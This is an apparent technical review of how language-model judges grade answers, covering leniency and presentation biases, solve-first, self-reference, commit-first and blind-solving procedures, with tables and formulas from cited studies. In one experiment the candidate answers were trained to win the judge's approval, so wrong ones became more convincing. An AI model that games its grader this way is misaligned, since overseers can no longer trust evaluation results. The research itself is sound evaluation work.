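A judge that has no solution to compare with can still be swayed by how an answer is written. Suppose one candidate assumes that Bob must return the same ball Alice gave him, and presents the resulting 1/6 in neatly numbered steps. Another gives the correct 1/3 in one line. A judge that goes by presentation makes both kinds of error, accepting the 1/6 and rejecting the 1/3.

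*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges' verdicts can be predicted from the writing alone. The judges read two solutions to a mathematics problem and decided whether both, one or neither was correct. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies or on sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, predicted these verdicts correctly about 70–75% of the time. The paper concluded that judges largely decide without regard to the reasoning.

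That conclusion goes too far, because word frequencies also reflect the topic, and so how hard the problem is. A classifier could do well by predicting "both correct" whenever the problem looks easy. Better models may also have a recognisable style, and then style would predict the verdicts even if the judge only checked the mathematics.

A later experiment is more convincing because it changed the text around an answer without changing the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3 8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Judges then saw the answers either alone or with Qwen's reasoning, and gave an immediate verdict. The table shows the share of correct and wrong answers each judge accepted, calculated from the paper's results.

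| Judge | Correct answers accepted: answer alone / with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone / with reasoning | Balanced accuracy: answer alone / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84% / 96% | 50% / 86% | 67% / 55% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 83% | 30% / 29% | 79% / 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% / 75% | 45% / 23% | 73% / 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 56% | 29% / 8% | 81% / 74% |

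Reading the reasoning brought Qwen3 8B close to chance because it started accepting most of the wrong answers. In one case, the reasoning placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and continued fluently to a wrong answer. The stronger judges became more sceptical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to reject many correct answers, and its balanced accuracy fell. Its plain accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but only because most of the answers were wrong.

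Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were the same. When the statements came at the end, it fell only to 39%. GPT-4o had been told to judge the answer, though it is perhaps reasonable to distrust a response that wanders off topic. Judges that reason before giving a verdict might be harder to sway.

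*RealMath-Eval* took 72 student solutions that a judge had marked at least two points too high or too low, and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge's marks were still off by at least two points on 64 of them, so the difficulty in those cases seems to have been the students' reasoning rather than poor style.

### The lean towards "correct"

A judge usually accepts an answer if it finds nothing wrong with it. When it can't see the flaws in wrong answers, it therefore rejects few correct answers but accepts many wrong ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this combination agreeableness bias.

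Lin and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call overconfidence, as the share of answers a judge marked correct minus the share that were actually correct. The figures below cover five of their 11 judges and are in percentage points.

| Judge | MMLU Pro | GSM8K | MT-Bench Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 5.7 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.0 | 3.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.2 | 1.0 | 29.0 |
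| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5 | 2.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.1 | 4.0 | 23.0 |

Every judge leaned towards "correct" on all three benchmarks. Larger models were not necessarily stricter. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B leaned more strongly towards "correct" than Gemma 3 4B, which is about a hundredth of its size. The writing column matters less here because in that task the judges were predicting people's preferences.

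The small numbers for GSM8K don't mean that the judges were more careful with arithmetic. If x is the share of answers that are correct, the lean equals

FPR × (1 − x) − (1 − TPR) × x

When almost all answers are correct, the judge has few wrong ones to accept, so the lean has to be small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that it can even turn negative.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI judges, cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, this judge will mark 44% as correct. If 90% are correct, it will mark 79% as correct. A judge with fixed error rates therefore overstates a model's accuracy most on hard problems, where most of the model's answers are wrong.

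Other studies also find more wrongful acceptances than wrongful rejections. In *SLMJury*, wrongful acceptances made up 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. The best judges in Stephan and colleagues' study recognised more than 95% of pairs in which both solutions were correct but had the most trouble when both were wrong.

Judges may accept wrong answers because they fail to find the error, at least on hard problems. A general habit of saying yes is probably not the cause, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" when answering ordinary yes-or-no questions.

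Some judges instead reject too many correct answers, so each judge's bias has to be measured separately. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test cited by *Checking the Checkers*, but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted solutions, which may have been easy to spot. Elasky and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 accepted too few correct answers to the grid puzzles, while other judges in their study accepted too many wrong ones.

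### Above, at or below chance

The table shows what each mechanism does with three answers to the bag problem.

| What the judge does | 1/3, in one terse line | 1/5, in one terse line | 1/6, in neat steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 1/5 and compares | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts | Rightly rejects |
| Goes by presentation | Wrongly rejects | Rightly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
| Accepts unless it sees an error, and sees none | Rightly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts |

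The first row involves two of the mechanisms, because the same wrong solution leads the judge both to reject the correct answer and to accept the wrong answer that matches that solution. Judge accuracy in the second row would be much higher if the correct answer were also the best written, as it often is when a strong model's answers are compared with a weak model's.

A simple model shows how the mechanisms combine on problems the judge fails. Suppose that for a share m of the answers, it compares the candidate with its own wrong solution, and that a wrong candidate matches this solution with probability q. For the remaining answers it goes by other signs, accepting a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is then

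1/2 + 1/2 × [(1 − m)(a − b) − mq]

Any ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones raises the score above 50%, and shared mistakes lower it. A bias towards answering "correct" that raises a and b equally doesn't change the score. In the next table, a − b is set to 0.4, which would be the case if, for example, the judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when it isn't comparing solutions.

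| Share of answers compared with a wrong solution | Mistakes match 10% of the time | Mistakes match 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 45% | 20% |

The average match rate on HELM's four-option questions is 60%. The rate may be much lower on open-ended problems, so a judge with a wrong solution should score closer to chance on them. This fits Yefan Zhou and colleagues' results on hard problems, where judges scored about 65% in mathematics but below 50% on logic and reading questions with few options.

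Judges with a balanced accuracy of 50% can also behave very differently. One judge might accept every answer, while another has a real ability to spot good answers that is cancelled out by shared mistakes. Their true and false positive rates distinguish them, since both rates are 100% for the first judge and much lower for the second.

A judge's general tendency to accept answers affects its accuracy in single grading but not in pairwise grading, where it has to choose one of the answers. The judge's own wrong solution also does less harm in pairwise grading. If that solution matches neither answer, the judge can still compare the two on other grounds, whereas in single grading it might reject a correct answer. This may partly explain why judges in the finance study by Krumdick and colleagues did better at pairwise grading on questions they had failed.

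### Errors by judges that know the answer

Judges would make some of their errors on hard problems even if they could solve those problems. In another example from Yefan Zhou and colleagues, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The answer is 13/18. Qwen2.5 72B first judged a self-contradictory solution from a small Llama model, rejected it and correctly worked out 13/18. It then judged a solution from GPT-4o that left out the case where both people choose 2 and got 25/36. Qwen followed the argument, called it logically sound and accepted it.

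Qwen could solve the problem but did not use that ability the second time, because GPT-4o's argument was consistent and lacked the kind of self-contradiction that had led it to check further before. Stronger models' mistakes are generally harder for judges to spot.

Judges also make mistakes they could avoid without solving the problem, such as accepting a punctuation mark as the answer to a mathematics problem. According to *Checking the Checkers*, responses such as a single symbol or a stock phrase for opening an argument raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. The rates were 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

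One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to compare a judge's errors on problems it solved with those on problems it failed. In Lin and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 405B appears to have accepted about 40% of wrong answers to MMLU Pro questions it had solved. If a judge like this accepted 60% on the questions it failed, at most 20 points of that would come from not knowing the answer, and possibly fewer, because those questions might have more tempting wrong answers. The two Gemini Flash models in the table of leanings were among the few that handled wrong answers to solved questions well. They also had the weakest lean towards "correct" on MMLU Pro, so leniency probably explains much of what the other judges got wrong there.

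A more direct test is to give the judge the correct answer and have it grade the same candidate answers again. If an error disappears, the judge probably made it because it didn't know the answer, and a stronger solver might avoid it. The remaining errors come from how the judge reads and compares answers, so a judge that solves more problems could still make them.

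## Making the judge solve the problem before grading

A judge may accept a wrong answer to a problem it could have solved, either because it never works the problem out or because the candidate answer sways its reasoning. Making the judge solve the problem before it grades is meant to prevent both. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this, which differ in whether the judge can see the candidate answer while solving and whether the judge or a fixed rule makes the final decision.

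### Four procedures

The correct answer to the circle problem from the start of the report is 56, and one candidate gets 8 by omitting a factor of seven. Each procedure handles that candidate differently.

A solve-first prompt gives the judge the problem, the candidate's solution and an instruction to solve the problem before grading, all in a single call. The judge writes its own solution, compares the two and gives a verdict. By then it has read the argument for 8, and it can drop its own result if that argument seems convincing.

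In self-reference, the judge first solves the problem in a separate call, without seeing the candidate's solution. In a second call, it sees the problem, its own solution as the reference answer, and the candidate's solution. The judge still gives the verdict, so it can mark the candidate's solution correct even when it disagrees with the reference.

Commit-first judging requires the judge to state a final answer in a fixed format, such as "My answer: 56", before it makes any comparison. The candidate passes only if its answer matches. Chenyu Zhou tested a version in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) where the prompt includes the candidate's solution from the start. Gozel describes a stricter version, where the judge sees only the question until it has committed to an answer.

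In blind solving, the judge solves the problem without ever seeing the candidate, and a program checks whether the candidate's final answer matches the judge's.

| Procedure | Candidate visible while the judge solves | What decides the verdict | Calls for one candidate | Calls for eight candidates to one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve-first prompt | Yes | The judge | 1 | 8 |
| Self-reference | No | The judge | 2 | 9 |
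| Commit-first judging, candidate in the prompt | Yes | Whether the answers match | 1 | 8 |
| Blind solving | No | Whether the answers match | 1 | 1 |

The number of calls only roughly indicates how much compute a method uses, because a call to solve a hard problem can be much longer than a call to compare two answers. With eight candidates, a solve-first prompt makes the judge solve the same problem eight times. Self-reference and blind solving can reuse one solution, which takes less compute, but an error in that solution then affects all eight verdicts.

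In pairwise grading, self-reference needs a third call to show the judge the two answers in both orders. Blind solving doesn't, because the judge sees neither answer and their order can't affect it. However, blind solving picks a winner only when exactly one of the answers matches the judge's own. If both or neither match, the result is a tie.

### From MT-Bench to the Arena-Hard prompt

The first two procedures date from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary math questions it could solve when asked separately. They tried two remedies on ten math questions, showing answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for 20 verdicts per prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

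GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt and 6 times with a prompt that told it to answer the question independently before grading. In many cases, its own solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 solve each question in advance and showed it that solution as a reference answer. This method, later named self-reference, reduced the failures to 3.

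The pattern is consistent with anchoring, but with only ten questions, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance.

The solve-first prompt spread further through Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 demanding requests from chatbot users. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the judge writes its own solution, then compares two responses and rates its preference on a five-point scale. The judge sees every pair in both orders, so testing one model takes 1,000 judgments. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this cost about $20.

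Tan and colleagues then tried the Arena-Hard prompt on JudgeBench, their set of 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answer. They compared it with a simple prompt in which they asked only which response was better. The table shows GPT-4o's judging accuracy (%) with each prompt.

| Prompt | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
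| Simple | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge got 20 more pairs right overall but one fewer in coding. If the two rows came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. It is probably smaller here because the judge saw the same pairs under both prompts, but the gain is still not firmly established.

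Solving first may also account for only part of the difference between the prompts. The simple prompt called for no explanation, so the Arena-Hard prompt added a written analysis of the two responses as well as the judge's own solution. Its five-point scale also allows ties, which JudgeBench's scoring rule partly credits. A fair test of the solving instruction would compare two prompts that both require reasoning and use the same scale, but only one would tell the judge to solve the problem.

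### What self-reference does to the link between solving and judging

Lin and colleagues tested self-reference on the same 11 judges and 21 tasks where they had found only a weak link between solving and judging. Each judge used its own answer from the solving test as the reference answer. In their example, Leo starts with 20 apples, gives half away, buys 12 and bakes 5 into a pie. The judge's reference answer is 17, and the candidate's answer is 11.

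The comparison prompt already told the judge to solve the problem first. The new prompt kept that instruction and added a reference solution produced earlier and independently. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the reference on a judge that is already supposed to solve the problem while grading.

On the three benchmarks discussed earlier, the partial correlation between solving and judging rose in all 33 cases, by about 0.35 on average. The number of correlations above 0.5 rose from 0 to 22.

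The mean rise was 0.26 on GSM8K's school arithmetic, 0.29 on MMLU Pro's exam questions and 0.52 on MT-Bench Writing, where the judge had to predict which of two replies people preferred. When there are only two possible answers, a judge that always trusts its reference grades every candidate correctly if the reference is right and incorrectly if it is wrong, so a high correlation is almost automatic. For problems with a correct answer, a rise of 0.25 to 0.3 is a better estimate than the overall average.

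The correlation gets stronger if the judge becomes more accurate on the questions it solved or less accurate on those it failed, so a stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean better judging. The first row below repeats an example from earlier in the report, and the other two show changes that have almost the same effect on the correlation. In all three, the judge solves 80% of the questions.

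| | Judging accuracy, solved | Judging accuracy, unsolved | Judging accuracy, all | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 60% | 84% | 0.33 |
| Better on solved questions | 98% | 50% | 88% | 0.60 |
| Worse on unsolved questions | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.58 |

Lin and colleagues argue that self-reference makes a model's solving accuracy a dependable guide to its judging accuracy, so someone without graded candidate answers can choose a judge from its results on ordinary benchmarks. They tested this only in single grading. Whether self-reference also improves the verdicts depends on how often the judge's reference is right.

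### Chenyu Zhou's comparison

Chenyu Zhou (July 2026) compared the other three procedures and found a far larger effect. The main judge was Qwen3 4B, a small model that solved 93% of the GSM8K problems on its own. A copy of the same model, which had to answer without first reasoning at length, produced the candidate answers, and only about 20% were correct. Training had also optimised these answers for the judge's approval, so the wrong ones were unusually convincing. A program checked all final answers against a key that the judge never saw.

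| Procedure | Problems | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 1,319 | 90.6% |
| Solve-first prompt | 128 | 71.9% |
| Commit-first judging, candidate in the prompt | 128 | 1.2% |
| Blind solving | 1,319 | 1.0% |

With ordinary grading, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to correctness. Telling it to solve the problem first, and to reject the answer if unsure, helped only a little. When the judge had to commit to its own answer, it gave the right one 97% of the time and accepted almost no wrong candidates. Having it solve the problem without seeing the candidate answer worked equally well, and it accepted 97% of correct answers.

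The 1.2% figure is imprecise. It comes from 128 problems and probably represents one accepted answer out of about 85 wrong ones, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 6%. The blind-solving figure is more precise because it is based on more than 1,000 wrong answers. Both uncertainties are small compared with the 71.9% figure.

The result also held for other models. With ordinary grading, Llama 3.1 8B accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With commit-first judging, the difference was 91 points, and Llama accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers. In another test, Qwen3 4B judged two sets of answers written by Gemma 3 12B. Qwen accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers with ordinary grading, and at most 2 of 196 when it solved the problems blind.

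Chenyu Zhou concludes that the decisive factor is whether the judge commits to an answer independently, regardless of whether it can see the candidate answer. The comparison supports the practical advice better than it supports this explanation, because the procedures also differ in other ways.

One difference between the two procedures is that the judge scores the candidate under the solve-first prompt, while a matching rule decides the verdict under commit-first judging. A judge that solved the problem correctly but then accepted an incorrect candidate would fail under the first procedure and succeed under the second, even if its own solution was equally independent in both. Self-reference, the only procedure missing from the experiment, would help separate the effect of an independent solution from the effect of who decides, because it gives the judge an independent solution but still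 lets the judge decide.

The judge may also have had less space to reason when it graded. The ordinary prompt limited its output to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and asked for the score before the explanation. Chenyu Zhou describes the solve-first prompt as this prompt with an extra instruction. If the limit and output format stayed the same, the judge may have given a score before solving anything. In the test with Gemma's answers, the blind solver could reason at length, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement could therefore come from solving the problem at all, whether or not the judge could see the candidate answer.

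Someone setting up a judge can hide the candidate while the judge solves the problem. This is no more expensive than showing it, and it rules out anchoring, whatever caused the 71.9%. Zheng and colleagues also observed GPT-4 copying candidates' mistakes into its own solutions, which is another reason to hide the candidate.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only judges that were small by 2026 standards, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, on grade-school arithmetic problems. Qwen3 4B could solve nearly all of these problems. The experiment shows that a judge can fail to use an ability it has, and that changing the procedure can bring that ability out. It gives no direct evidence about problems the judge cannot solve.

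### Why matching limits wrong acceptances

Chenyu Zhou also proves a limit on how many wrong answers a judge can accept if it solves the problem independently and decides by matching. Let S be the judge's answer, A the candidate's answer and C the correct one. The judge accepts when S = A. If the candidate is wrong, then A differs from C, so a judge that accepts it must have given an answer that differs from C as well. In other words, the judge can accept a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong. Therefore

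FPR = P(S = A | A ≠ C) ≤ P(S ≠ C | A ≠ C) = 1 − p

where FPR is the false positive rate and p is the judge's solving accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. With p at 93%, the judge can accept at most 7% of wrong answers.

The inequality would hold even for a judge that copied the candidate's answer, as long as p were its accuracy while copying. Independence matters because researchers can then measure p in advance by having the judge solve the problems alone. If the candidate influences the judge, the judge may be much less accurate while grading than it was alone, and the limit calculated from the earlier measurement no longer applies.

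Candidates tend to fail on harder problems, so p may be lower than the judge's accuracy on the whole set. A judge that solves 93% of a benchmark might solve only 80% of the problems that a strong candidate gets wrong, which would raise the limit from 7% to 20%.

The observed rate is usually below the limit, because two wrong answers don't always agree. If they match with probability q when both are wrong, then

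FPR = (1 − p) × q

In Chenyu Zhou's experiment, 1.2% of wrong answers accepted and a limit of 7% imply that q was about 17%.

Earlier, the balanced accuracy of a judge that only compares answers came out as (p + 1) / 2, on the assumption that wrong answers never match. Allowing for matches, and with the same p on the problems that the candidate got right, it is

[p + 1 − (1 − p) × q] / 2

The judge's accuracy falls to p, the share of problems it solves, if its wrong answers always match the wrong answers it grades. For a judge that solves 93% of the problems, accuracy is between 93% and 96.5%. The guarantee is weaker for a judge that solves fewer problems, and one that solves 30% could accept up to 70% of wrong answers.

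Chenyu Zhou also uses the limit to detect anchoring. If a judge supposedly solves a problem alone and then compares answers, but accepts more wrong answers than its solving accuracy allows, the candidate's answer must have influenced its solution. With the solve-first prompt, the judge exceeded the limit by 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649. Zhou proves that when the excess is Δ, the candidate's answer and the judge's own answer share at least 2Δ² nats of information. Here that is 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip.

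This calculation assumes that the judge followed the instruction to solve the problem first and then compare answers. A judge that instead scored the answer by how plausible it looked could exceed the limit by the same amount. Exceeding the limit is therefore a reliable sign that the judge isn't working as intended, but it doesn't identify the cause. This is easy to check when an answer key exists, because it requires only the judge's solving accuracy and false positive rate.

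### Judges trained to solve while judging

The procedures so far need only a prompt and perhaps a comparison program. Some researchers have instead trained judges to do more of the reasoning themselves. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small Gemma models to check a candidate's solution in writing and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. Earlier trained verifiers mostly returned only a score.

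In one of their examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The candidate solution divides 90 by the total of 7.5 hours and concludes that editing took 12% of the time. The trained verifier checks the solution step by step, and at the division it writes the calculation it expected, 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%. It therefore solves parts of the problem itself, but while reading the candidate solution and following the same approach. This works well for catching a wrong calculation, but an omission like the missing factor of seven in the circle problem could be harder to catch, because no written step is wrong.

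The verifiers were useful for choosing among answers. On its own, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K problems, and it solved 93.4% when a Gemma 2 9B verifier picked the best of its answers. By default, the verifier checked every answer 32 times and averaged the results, so the method can need far more model calls than any of the prompts above.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether learning to solve problems makes a model better at checking them. They trained on a weighted sum of two objectives:

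L = L(verification) + λ × L(correct solutions)

Each L measures how badly the model predicts that kind of training text, and λ sets how much the solutions count. When λ is 0, the model is trained only on verification. Adding correct solutions improved verification on all the tasks tested, although adding too many made it worse. This is evidence that learning to solve problems and learning to verify solutions support each other in training, but it doesn't show that a judge should write a full solution before each verdict, since the verifiers didn't do that.

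*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. Its judges, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, choose the better of two responses. The prompt makes the judge first classify the request as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes a weighted list of criteria. For reasoning, it solves the problem and uses its solution to evaluate both responses. The judge sees both responses throughout and makes the decision itself, so this is a trained form of the solve-first prompt. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for a correct solution.

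The paper adds the parts of the method one at a time to a Qwen2.5 32B model and reports accuracy on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs.

| Judge | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 86.3% |
| With reinforcement learning | 94.4% |
| With instructions to write criteria as well | 94.2% |
| With sorting into chat and reasoning as well | 96.3% |
| Full method, which first imitates stronger models' judgments | 95.2% |

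Sorting sends reasoning problems to the solve-first instructions, so the rise from 94.2% to 96.3% is the table's closest measure of the value of solving. It is an imperfect measure because sorting also keeps the judge from applying chat criteria to these problems. Most of the improvement came earlier, from training the model to give correct verdicts. There was also little room for solving to raise accuracy further. Tan and colleagues report that the best models reach up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning data, probably because similar data is widely used in training.

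A judge can be trained to give verdicts without writing its own solution, as in *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trains a solver and a judge on separate tasks. The judge sees a problem and a candidate's solution, predicts 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and earns a reward when the prediction matches a hidden label. Such a judge might learn to spot errors that it couldn't have avoided as a solver, but it also has no answer of its own to compare with a persuasive candidate's.

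The generative verifiers and RM-R1 both let the judge see the candidate while solving, and neither accepts answers by matching. Training could still make a judge less prone to anchoring, since a judge that follows a wrong candidate loses reward. Measuring this would require comparing the same trained judge with the candidate visible and hidden.

### What evaluation software does by default

Commit-first judging is simple to set up, but common evaluation software doesn't do it. In September 2026, Gozel published a survey of the default judge prompts and documentation examples in eight frameworks: DeepEval, Ragas, Promptfoo, OpenAI Evals, Braintrust autoevals, LangChain, Arize Phoenix and MLflow. Developers often copy these templates when they first build an evaluation.

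Of the survey's 27 configurations, Gozel set aside three that grade subjective tasks, for which committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 uses commit-first judging. They all put the question, the candidate and any reference answer into a single call and ask for an overall verdict or score.

Nine of the 24 tell the judge to work through the problem step by step while it can see the candidate answer. All nine contain the same distinctive typing error, so they appear to derive from a single prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a similar instruction cut GPT-4's failures from 14 to 6. Gozel calls this the version that doesn't work, citing the 71.9% in Chenyu Zhou's experiment, but that is too sweeping a conclusion from one small judge grading answers optimised for its approval. The instruction offers no guarantee, and a more reliable procedure is available.

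Thirteen configurations give the judge a reference answer. If an expert wrote that answer, the judge has less need to solve the problem itself, and grading responses against its own answer instead could make its verdicts worse. The lack of judges that commit to their own answer before grading is a bigger problem where users have no answer key.

The findings describe particular versions of the software, and teams often change the defaults. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, published the version, file location and digital fingerprint behind each verdict so that others can check them. Users of these frameworks can see which procedure theirs follows by reading the prompt it sends. If the prompt already contains the candidate's answer when the judge starts solving, and the judge then gives a score, it is at best a solve-first prompt.

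### Where matching answers does not work

Commit-first judging and blind solving both need a short final answer that a program or another model can compare. Comparing answers takes some care, since 1/3, 2/6 and 0.333 may all be meant as the same answer. The checking program in *ReSI-Math* handles multiple-choice options, integers, decimals, fractions, roots, coordinates and symbolic expressions.

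Matching also doesn't check the reasoning, so it would be the wrong rule for Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions, where a response fails if it contains any error.

When a problem has many correct answers, a judge that solves it first may reject correct answers that differ from its own. For example, there are six ways to write 100 as the sum of two prime numbers, including 3 + 97 and 47 + 53. A judge that always solved the problem correctly, but chose one of the six at random and accepted only that one, would accept only about 17% of correct answers. The judge can avoid this by checking the candidate directly, which takes one addition and two primality tests.

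Programs pose the same difficulty, because two correct programs can look completely different. Chenyu Zhou adapted commit-first judging to coding tasks by having the judge outline its own algorithm before assessing the candidate. For each task, Qwen3 8B judged 16 programs, and Zhou selected one that it accepted, if any. With ordinary grading, the share of selected programs that the judge accepted was 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. The gap was 23 points when the judge first committed to an outline, and making it write a complete runnable program gave the same result. The improvement was much smaller than on arithmetic, perhaps because the tasks were harder for the judge, and perhaps because it had to decide for itself whether two different programs were equivalent. Running both programs on the same inputs would restore an exact comparison, but only on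 those inputs.

A proof has no final answer to match, since the statement to be proved is part of the question. The judge can write its own proof, but a valid candidate proof may take a completely different route, and an invalid one may resemble the judge's except for one unjustified step. Having its own proof may help the judge recognise the difficult parts, but it still has to check the candidate proof line by line, unless that proof is in a formal language that a computer can verify.

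Essays and advice are even less likely to have an answer to match. The closest equivalent is for the judge to commit to its standards, and Chenyu Zhou suggests fixed rubrics for future work. RM-R1 already has its judge write criteria before evaluating chat responses. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge gave accuracy a weight of 40% and then marked down a response that listed symptoms that aren't typical. But it could see both responses when it wrote the criteria, so they could have influenced which criteria it chose. Writing the criteria in a separate call, without the responses, would prevent that. The judge would still have to know which symptoms are typical, because giving accuracy a 40% weight doesn't supply that information.

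## When the judge's own solution is wrong

If a judge gets 8 for the circle problem and accepts only candidates that match, it will reject the correct answer, 56, and accept every candidate that left out the same factor of seven. Making a judge solve the problem first helps when it can solve it, but can push its accuracy below chance on problems it gets wrong.

### Matching against a wrong solution

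For a judge that decides strictly by matching, the formula from the previous section is

balanced accuracy = [p + 1 − (1 − p) × q] / 2

where p is the judge's solving accuracy, assumed to be the same whether the candidate is right or wrong, and q is the chance that a wrong judge gives the same answer as a wrong candidate.

If the judge never solves the problem, p is 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − q) / 2. A judge that relies on matching alone then rejects every correct answer and accepts only wrong answers that share its mistake, so its accuracy is never better than chance (50%).

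Pairwise grading gives the same result if a tie counts as half a point. A judge with the right solution picks the right answer. A judge with a wrong solution picks the wrong answer with probability q. Otherwise its solution matches neither answer, which is a tie.

For matching to beat chance, p has to be greater than q / (1 + q). The table shows how this depends on q.

| Chance that wrong answers match (q) | Balanced accuracy, never solves | Solves 30% | Solves 70% | Solving accuracy needed to beat chance |
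|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.0% | 61.5% | 83.5% | 9% |
| 30% | 35.0% | 54.5% | 80.5% | 23% |
| 60% | 20.0% | 44.0% | 76.0% | 38% |

Average accuracy can hide the problems where matching fails. With q at 30%, a judge that solves each problem in 70% of attempts has a balanced accuracy of 80.5% on each. A judge that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average, but it scores 100% on the problems it solves and 35% on the others.

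### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often a model repeats its own mistakes. Each model answered each problem eight times. If n of the answers are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random coincide is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

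The main comparison used Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can run with reasoning on or off. On three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, wrong answers coincided 10–38% of the time without reasoning and 19–59% with it. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, they coincided 59–65% of the time without reasoning and 74–77% with it.

These rates apply most directly when a judge grades answers from a copy of itself. Answers from different models probably match less often on open-ended problems, though Kim and colleagues found high match rates between them on multiple-choice questions.

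With reasoning, the share of problems the models failed, meaning they got them right in fewer than half of their attempts, fell from 37% to 14% on average. But their mistakes on the problems they still failed became more uniform. For Qwen3 32B on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%, which would lower the balanced accuracy of matching on never-solved problems from 35% to 26%. The rise also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi limited to problems where both versions made at least two errors, so it isn't just because the reasoning models were left with harder problems.

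### Judges that can overrule their own solution

Self-reference is less rigid than matching because the judge can overrule its own solution. Krumdick and colleagues tested self-reference on their expert-graded questions. Each cell below gives Cohen's kappa first without a reference answer, then with the judge's own answer as the reference.

| Judge | Pairwise, solved | Pairwise, unsolved | Single, solved | Single, unsolved |
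|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.23 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 | −0.08 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.37 | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.14 |

In pairwise grading, all five judges improved on the questions they had solved, but on those they had failed, four got worse and Phi-4 stayed at chance. GPT-4o's drop, from 0.30 to 0.16, was the largest and the only one to exceed the margin of error, though narrowly. If there were no ties, this drop would mean that GPT-4o chose the right answer in 58% of pairs instead of 65%.

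With q at 30%, strict matching to the reference would give a kappa of about −0.18 on the unsolved questions, lower than the judges' kappa. The judges may have done better because they could disagree with their reference. The experts also failed a response for any error, so a reference they had marked wrong could still contain a lot of correct material.

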